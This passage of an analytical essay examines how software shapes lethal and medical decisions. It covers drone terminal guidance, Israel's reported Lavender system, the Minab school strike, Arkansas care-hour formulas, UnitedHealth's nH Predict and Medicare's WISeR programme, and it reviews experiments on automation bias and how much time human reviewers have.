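*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Both sides want the technology because of gains like these, although the figures come from wartime experience and not from a controlled trial. The study also found that the software mainly supported Ukrainian pilots and had not replaced them.

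A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system under the Red Cross definition, because a person chose the target. But the pilot can lose the chance to change their mind. At 60 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 30 seconds, which is long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or for a civilian to walk up to the vehicle. The pilot may be able to break off the attack if the link holds, but the software is most useful when the link has failed.

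The tracker may also lose the object, for example when a vehicle drives under trees. If the drone then breaks off or continues to the last known position, it is still acting on the pilot's choice of target, even if the attack fails. If it searches for another vehicle that resembles the first, it has started to select targets. A software update could add this behavior without changing the drone's appearance.

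Some evidence suggests that developers are already going further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer made for AI. The agency belongs to one side in the war, and its examination of a drone's components can indicate what the drone might be able to do but not how crews use it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer described much more modest performance, saying that semi-autonomous targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. That figure covers only missed targets, not how often such software picks the wrong object. A developer who lowers the threshold for a match to catch camouflaged vehicles should expect more wrong matches too.

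There is good evidence from 2025 and 2026 that drones complete attacks on targets a pilot has marked, but little that they routinely choose their own targets.

### Lavender

People can also lose control even when every attack needs their approval. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used such systems first-hand.

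According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them among everybody else and rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Suspicious features included being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. As with a weapon's target profile, staff had to set a threshold, and the number of people listed rose and fell as they moved it. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names.

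Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. The army then approved its general use, and officers no longer had to examine the underlying data or find out why the system had picked a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was male. The system was known to have wrongly picked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, where the army often bombed him. The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

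The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

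The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A program that cross-references intelligence can also rank people, and officers under pressure may not have carried out the independent examination that the rules required. The real disagreement is over what happened between the appearance of a name and the approval of a strike. Only the military's records could settle that, and it has not published them.

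Human Rights Watch examined Israel's digital tools in September 2024 and concluded that Lavender does use machine learning to score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It pointed out that the training method starts from a group of people already labelled as militants and searches for others like them, so a mistake in the first group spreads to the results. In December 2024 the New York Times reported, after interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike.

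That order makes it hard to infer anything about Lavender from the death toll. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they do not measure the software's accuracy. If a program correctly identifies a militant and an officer approves a bomb that also kills his wife and children, the civilian deaths result from the officer's decision and the rules that allowed it. An error rate would have to come from checking the names, as in the sample where one in ten was wrong.

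### What software did before the Minab strike

Commentators quickly blamed AI for the deaths at Minab, but US officials have said very little on the record about its possible role. Hegseth's office referred questions about it to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said of the Iran campaign generally that AI helped staff process large amounts of information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, as paraphrased in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

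Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but none of the investigators' reported findings contradicts its claim about the software.

Other details come from unnamed officials. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military uses of its models. By September officials had told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent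 intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

CNN's reporting points to a different failure. The New Arab's summary of it, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform for users to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if commanders saw them and other staff did not. The difference matters for responsibility because a commander who sees a warning and carries on has taken a known risk, while staff who wrongly assume that software is checking the data have misunderstood their tools.

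Reports about the images are also hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites the New York Times for the claim that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial images already showed the walls and the playground by then.

People had classified the site as military, and the record stayed wrong after the site changed. There is no evidence here that a program looked at a school and mistook it for a barracks. A planner with the same database and a paper list could have made the same mistake. Reportedly, the software carried the wrong classification through the early stages very fast, and some staff believed it was also checking the data. The officials' account does not establish whether Maven or the people using it recommended the school as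 one of the first day's targets. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An automatic check was therefore possible, but that does not make its absence in February a malfunction.

The legal findings do not depend on the software. Human Rights Watch argued in its news release *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence in itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*, the mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It cited US forces' failure to update their information or confirm that the building was a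 military objective.

The Pentagon may not release its own findings for some time. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times). Officially, the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force the findings' release.

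### How many minutes a reviewer has

Whether a person can examine a target properly depends partly on simple arithmetic. If reviewers share the work equally and each target needs one of them, then:

minutes per target = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. How many people reviewed the targets, and how long they had, is not public. The table uses 1,000 targets and assumes each reviewer works 12 hours (720 minutes) a day. Since planners prepared the first strikes before the war began, it also includes a case with five days for review.

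| Assumed reviewers | Time per target, one day of review | Time per target, five days of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 6 hours |

The first row matches the reported size of Centcom's civilian-harm team after the cuts, and the second matches its size before them. Nobody has reported that this team reviewed every target, but the figures give an idea of the workload if it had. One person reviewing every target in a day would have had less than a minute for each site and its surroundings.

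These averages probably overstate the time available, because a target normally needs several kinds of specialist. If five people had to look at each target in turn, 50 reviewers working for one day would have 7.2 minutes each per target instead of 36, and the lawyers would have less if there were only a few among the 50. But some targets need little attention, such as an air base that analysts have watched for years or a radar station in the desert with few civilians nearby.

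Software that builds target lists faster gives the same reviewers more targets to check in the same working day. If a staff used to propose 100 targets a day and now proposes 1,000, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each target unless the commander adds people or accepts a slower campaign.

At 20 seconds each, checking the 37,000 Lavender names would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. If the reported figures are right, the checks were brief partly because of how many people commanders chose to assign and how quickly they wanted to strike, not only because the list was long.

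More time might not have saved the school at Minab. A reviewer who spent an hour comparing the target list with the main database would have found that they matched, because the list's classification came from that database. A recent satellite image or the analyst's 2019 note could have revealed the mistake in minutes. But the reviewer would also have had to be willing to go against the list, and the Patriot incidents and experiments on overtrust give reason to doubt that people reliably are.

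## How software decides who gets care and how much

Reviewers of care decisions usually have more time than military staff who check a list of targets, and the person affected can find out about the decision and contest it, though both advantages are smaller than they sound. In three American programmes, software has taken over part of the decision about who gets care. Arkansas used a formula to set how many hours of help disabled people received at home. The insurer UnitedHealth used a prediction of how long older patients would need nursing care after hospital. Since January 2026, the federal government has paid companies to use AI to screen requests for certain treatments.

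### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the public health programme for Americans with low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person got (Associated Press, 2018). In January 2016 the state merged two older schemes into ARChoices and began to set hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees Medicaid, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool", according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

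The state had used an assessment called ArPath since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. The program now also used the assessment to assign each person to a group and set their number of hours. Recipients with profound physical disabilities told a court that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, leaving too few to meet their needs. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half.

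The circuit court temporarily stopped the department from cutting these recipients' hours of care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). According to Justia's summary, the justices held that the lower court had properly found irreparable harm and had reasonably concluded that the recipients were likely to win. The justices also held that the recipients could sue without first going through the department's own appeals process. This matters because an individual appeal can correct a wrong answer on one person's assessment but is a poor way to challenge a formula that applies to everyone.

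*Ledgerwood* concerned temporary relief, so the justices did not decide how many hours anyone needed or whether a state may use a formula at all. The next ruling, on 14 May 2018, was also about procedure. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given adequate public notice of the algorithm, and barred its use until the department had properly adopted a rule. The department responded with an emergency rule. A week after his first order, Griffen issued a second and told the department's lawyers to explain why he should not hold the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). By then the programme served about 8,800 people.

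The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented Griffen's order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

CMS ruled out one obvious remedy, which was to let nurses depart from the formula. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, an official told the state that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that nurses therefore could not allocate hours by their own judgement. So federal policy, not the software, prevented anyone who met the recipient from overriding the result. Kemp's dissent pointed out that the department had not shown that it ever asked CMS about other methods.

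Two state legislative committees on public health recommended against the department's rules after hearing disabled recipients testify that their hours had fallen to inadequate levels. A subcommittee approved the rules anyway, although its chairman, Kim Hammer, said the formula was "not the system we want serving the needs of Arkansans with disabilities", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

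Recipients could appeal their own allocation, but a person who loses help with washing and eating cannot easily wait for a hearing. The Arkansas Department of Human Services later proposed changing its manual so that benefits continue during an appeal unless the recipient opts out. The department would then bear the cost of the delay, and this would probably help most recipients more than an explanation of the formula.

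### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person. After a fall or a stroke, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer decides whether to pay for the stay and when to stop paying.

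UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care using a program called nH Predict. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. In one document, naviHealth projected 16.6 days for a patient who entered a facility on 3 June 2019, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. UnitedHealth says it started using nH Predict in July 2019, after this stay began, so the case illustrates how naviHealth's predictions could work but not what UnitedHealth did with them.

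UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and care teams plan. According to the company, people make the decision in up to two stages. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or similar professionals, can approve a stay but cannot deny one. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. In the terms used earlier, this would make nH Predict a decision-support system that both coordinators and medical directors may disregard.

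A patient whose coverage ends can appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer, but must decide whether to pay for care in the meantime. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

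### The allegations and the lawsuit

Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If managers applied the target to each patient, the margin on a stay of 16.6 days would be about four hours. If they applied it to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay much longer than predicted only if others left earlier than predicted.

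No court has ruled on whether any of this happened. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported that in February 2025 a judge let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract. Federal law displaced several of their other claims. The surviving claims depend on the insurer's documents, in which it said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The patients' lawyers therefore have to prove that the company promised human decisions and did not provide them, but they do not have to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate.

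The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the patients much of the evidence they need. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. It may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the program. UnitedHealth had objected that some requests wrongly assumed that nH Predict made coverage decisions, but the court left that question for later in the case.

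That question will stay open for some time. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing over money. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), people overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the "filed rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. Some of the plaintiffs are dying, and in July the executors of William Hull's estate were to take his place, as Asp (2026) requested in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*.

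### What the Senate figures measure

The best-known numbers about UnitedHealth come from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. The table shows the initial denial rates for each type of facility.

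| Insurer | Skilled nursing facilities, 2019 | 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 | 2022 | Long-term acute care hospitals, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 71.4% | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 48.1% | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's increase is large, and the staff found no sign that its members had become less in need of care. But there are reasons not to attribute all of it to nH Predict. The figures cover requests to enter a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about cutting stays short. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, although a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using it "to determine optimal" placement. The company said the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

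Evidence before the Minnesota court shows that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for the other two types of facility, inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care. Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 75,000 in 2022. Roughly 21,000 of the 52,000 additional denials came from those two types, so something other than nH Predict must explain a good part of the rise. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly, although it had also contracted with naviHealth since 2017.

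The staff did find evidence about a different program, a model UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for human review. According to minutes of an internal committee, requests were handled faster and more were denied, because reviewers now saw evidence against the requests that the first reviewers had missed. If so, the software improved the reviews. But the model may instead have drawn reviewers' attention to reasons for refusing. To find out which happened, independent clinicians would have to read the same files without seeing what the model had flagged. The committee tentatively approved the model in May.

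### WISeR and payment for savings

Most people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, have rarely needed permission before treatment. An experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) changes this for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It began on 1 January 2026 and applies to treatment given on or after 15 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

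A doctor or supplier can either send a request before treatment, which a private company assesses with AI and then affirms or does not affirm, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Ensemble's *The WISeR Model*, written for health-care providers, explains that a licensed clinician must review a request before the company refuses to affirm it. The software can therefore help a request through but cannot refuse one without a clinician. The public does not know how much the clinician sees or for how long. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has sued for records because so little is known about the companies' systems.

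The companies earn a percentage of the spending they avert. If the share were 10 per cent, for example, a refusal that stopped a $10,000 treatment would earn the company $1,000, while an approval would earn it nothing. According to Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, the government responds to criticism of this incentive by saying that payments also depend on appeal rates, decision speed and surveys of providers. These adjustments could restrain a careless company, but the one based on appeals is probably weaker than it looks because of how appeals work.

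The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can formally appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A doctor whose request is refused must therefore either treat the patient and risk not being paid, or give up the chance to appeal. If most doctors give up, a company can refuse many requests and still have a low appeal rate. DLA Piper also cites earlier Medicare audits by contractors on contingency fees, whose denials led to a large backlog of appeals. A bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would stop WISeR and any similar experiment.

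Early results give little evidence of whether the decisions are right. Hospitals told Congress that patients were waiting longer for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*, a summary of a news article from April 2026. Hospitals have an interest in the programme's failure, but they also know when they submitted a request and when they received an answer.

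The savings from prior authorization under Medicare's WISeR model may be modest at first. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, finds that skin substitutes for wounds account for the vast majority of spending on the services WISeR covers. Higher prices drove most of the growth in that spending, and prior authorization does not affect prices. The analysis also notes that prior authorization in Medicare Advantage has drawn criticism for delaying and denying necessary care.

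### The case for a formula

There is a serious argument for CMS's refusal to let Arkansas nurses set hours. When nurses use their own judgement, two people with the same needs may get different hours because one nurse is more generous or one family argues better. A formula assigns the same hours to people whose assessment answers are the same. It also makes the rule visible, at least in principle, so lawyers and legislators can challenge it as a whole. The Arkansas recipients could show a court an average cut of 43 per cent partly because the same method had applied to all of them.

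But if the assessment leaves out something that makes a person harder to care for, a consistent formula will give too few hours to every such person, and nurses will have no discretion to add more. The tracking condition is a useful test here because the number of hours should change when a relevant reason changes. CMS's position ruled out a reasonable compromise, in which a nurse could depart from the formula with written reasons and the agency could check the departures for favouritism.

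The cost argument is also reasonable. Medicare cannot pay for everything providers want to sell, and a longer stay in a nursing facility is not always better for the patient. UnitedHealth notes that Congress created the private plans partly to contain costs, and that CMS accepts such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Some studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving the hospital than traditional Medicare patients and did as well or better.

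That supports reviewing expensive stays, but it does not show whether a particular refusal was sound, and what saves an insurer money may not save the public money. According to one assessment that the Senate staff cite, the government spent 22 per cent more on Medicare Advantage in 2024 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. CVS estimated that it saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. In a later test, it found that a model built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits because it approved too many cases that the company thought it should deny. Reviews also take up doctors' time. In an American Medical Association survey described in The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*, practices completed an average of 40 requests per physician per week.

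### What reversal rates leave out

The "90% error rate" that many news stories and posts attribute to nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800.

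The general relation is:

share of all denials that were wrong = (share appealed × share reversed) + (share not appealed × error rate among those not appealed)

Appeal statistics provide everything needed to calculate the overall error rate except the error rate among decisions that were never appealed. If we assume that every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, we can find the lowest and highest possible overall rates by setting the unknown rate to zero and then to 100 per cent.

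| Data | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023, from HEALTH CARE un-covered | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Insurers' denied claims, from The Hertel Report | 7% | 67% | 4.7% | 97.7% |

The ranges are wide because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a determined relative, or a doctor who will write letters. This makes the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all denials. But some of the sickest patients are too ill to appeal, and some die before they can, so many bad denials may go uncontested. A denial can also be reversed because a missing document arrived late, even though the first reviewer made no mistake on the evidence available.

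Insurers can also affect their reversal rates. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, so that staff could act on them earlier. The stated aim was to make the correct decision sooner. But if the company corrected only those cases, its reversal rate would fall while the errors that nobody appealed would remain.

A better method is to have independent experts review a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13 per cent of them met Medicare's coverage rules. For the whole year, that would mean 84,812 requests wrongly refused. This is a serious failure rate, but far below 90 per cent. The sample covered insurers generally, so it does not provide an error rate for nH Predict.

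An error rate for denials is also different from an error rate for predictions. To test the predictions, researchers would need to know how many days of care patients needed, including patients for whom the program predicted too many. They cannot compare the prediction with the actual length of stay, because if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the prediction will look perfect even if the patient needed more care.

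### When a recommendation settles the matter

Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days of care for a woman with a broken hip, and on day 16 she still cannot climb the stairs to her flat. Her care coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. If managers compare the coordinator's cases with the predictions, only approval counts against the coordinator, so she refers the case. The medical director then reviews a case in which a colleague has declined to approve more days, and may well agree that the patient could manage at home with visits.

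Everyone in this example followed the process UnitedHealth describes. Neither the software nor the coordinator denied coverage, and a physician reviewed the file. But the prediction determined when the woman's coverage came into question, and the target determined how doubtful cases were decided. The Minnesota court's order to produce records on coordinators' pay, evaluation and discipline may therefore matter more than access to the source code would have. The Senate staff likewise thought the most disturbing practices came from informal pressure on employees, which rarely appears in code or official documents.

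Reviewers may follow a machine's output even without targets or rewards that encourage it, a tendency known as automation bias. CVS said its software could not issue final denials and that the company did not direct reviewers to read the software's notes, but the reviewers could see them.

The woman can still appeal, and she might win. But she has to decide within days, while recovering from surgery, whether to stay and perhaps owe thousands of dollars. If she goes home, the recommendation becomes final and no one outside the company will examine the decision. Requiring a clinician to review every refusal, as WISeR already does, does not change her position or the coordinator's targets. Paying for care until an appeal is decided would help her, and so would auditing cases like hers even when no one appeals.

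## Why a human reviewer may not be in control

The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names could have rejected any of them, and UnitedHealth says its medical directors may disregard nH Predict. But the authority to disagree with a machine is of little use to someone who trusts it too readily, has no time to think, sees only what it shows, or can no longer do the job without it. These causes tend to reinforce each other. A rushed reviewer relies more on the machine and so gets less practice at working without it.

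### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using diagnostic software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when staff at Centcom reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Most experiments study errors of commission, which are easier to produce in a laboratory.

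Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the part of a drone operator. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

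In the laboratory version, 135 people got 72.1 per cent of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In an online version with 423 people, they changed their answer in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that displayed its answer in a plain text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanoid that talked and gestured.

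Whether this was overtrust depends partly on what the participants could know. Nobody told them which answers were right, and those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100. Someone that unsure has some reason to listen to a partner that claims to process images. But participants in the online version rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although its answers were random. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting and recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

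Specialists also defer to the machine. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

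| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table does not show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. The product was also imaginary, and a hospital might soon stop trusting software that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases. Even so, very experienced specialists misjudged more than half of the mammograms on which the suggestion was wrong.

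In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers correctly found nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group's 30 readings probably came from three people reading ten scans each, so the result for very experienced readers may only show that those three were careful.

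### Familiarity with AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowing more about AI protects people from relying on it too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this.

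The curve is plausible, but some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. A person who never switched would show no automation bias but would also learn nothing from a good adviser.

Kahn and Horowitz later ran the same experiment at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how often 236 cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university followed wrong AI advice. It counts only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, AI background and practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when the experimenters described it as thoroughly tested as when they described it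 as still in training.

This is the best available evidence on military personnel, and it suggests that automation bias is not inevitable. But West Point selects its students, so the experiment cannot show that training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also got 77 per cent right during practice on a two-choice question, while the public got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing, so the public had little to lose by taking advice.

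The same article reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice.

People's choices are a better guide to how much a machine influenced them than their own accounts are. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on moral decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. Their accounts may be accurate, particularly since people are more sceptical of moral advice than of a judgement about an image. But people who defer to a machine can usually find their own reasons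 for the decision, so their explanations cannot settle how much it influenced them.

### Time and independent information

Few experiments isolate the effect of a short deadline. People in Horowitz and Kahn's study were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch their answers in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit (7 or 10 seconds) and how much of the aircraft was hidden. A more persuasive argument is that someone with less than a minute to review a target cannot order a new satellite image, however sceptical they are.

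Long quiet periods also weaken human control. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes an American general asking Army researchers how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone. After hours of watching a machine work properly, an operator needs time to understand what is happening before stepping in, and the emergency may be over by then.

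Repetition can also make approval automatic. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that kept stopping with unexplained error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, and did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses.

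More time helps only if the reviewer has something reliable to check the machine against, and the database at Minab was faulty. The West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image they had glimpsed. This probably explains part of the difference in how often the two groups deferred to the machine, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much.

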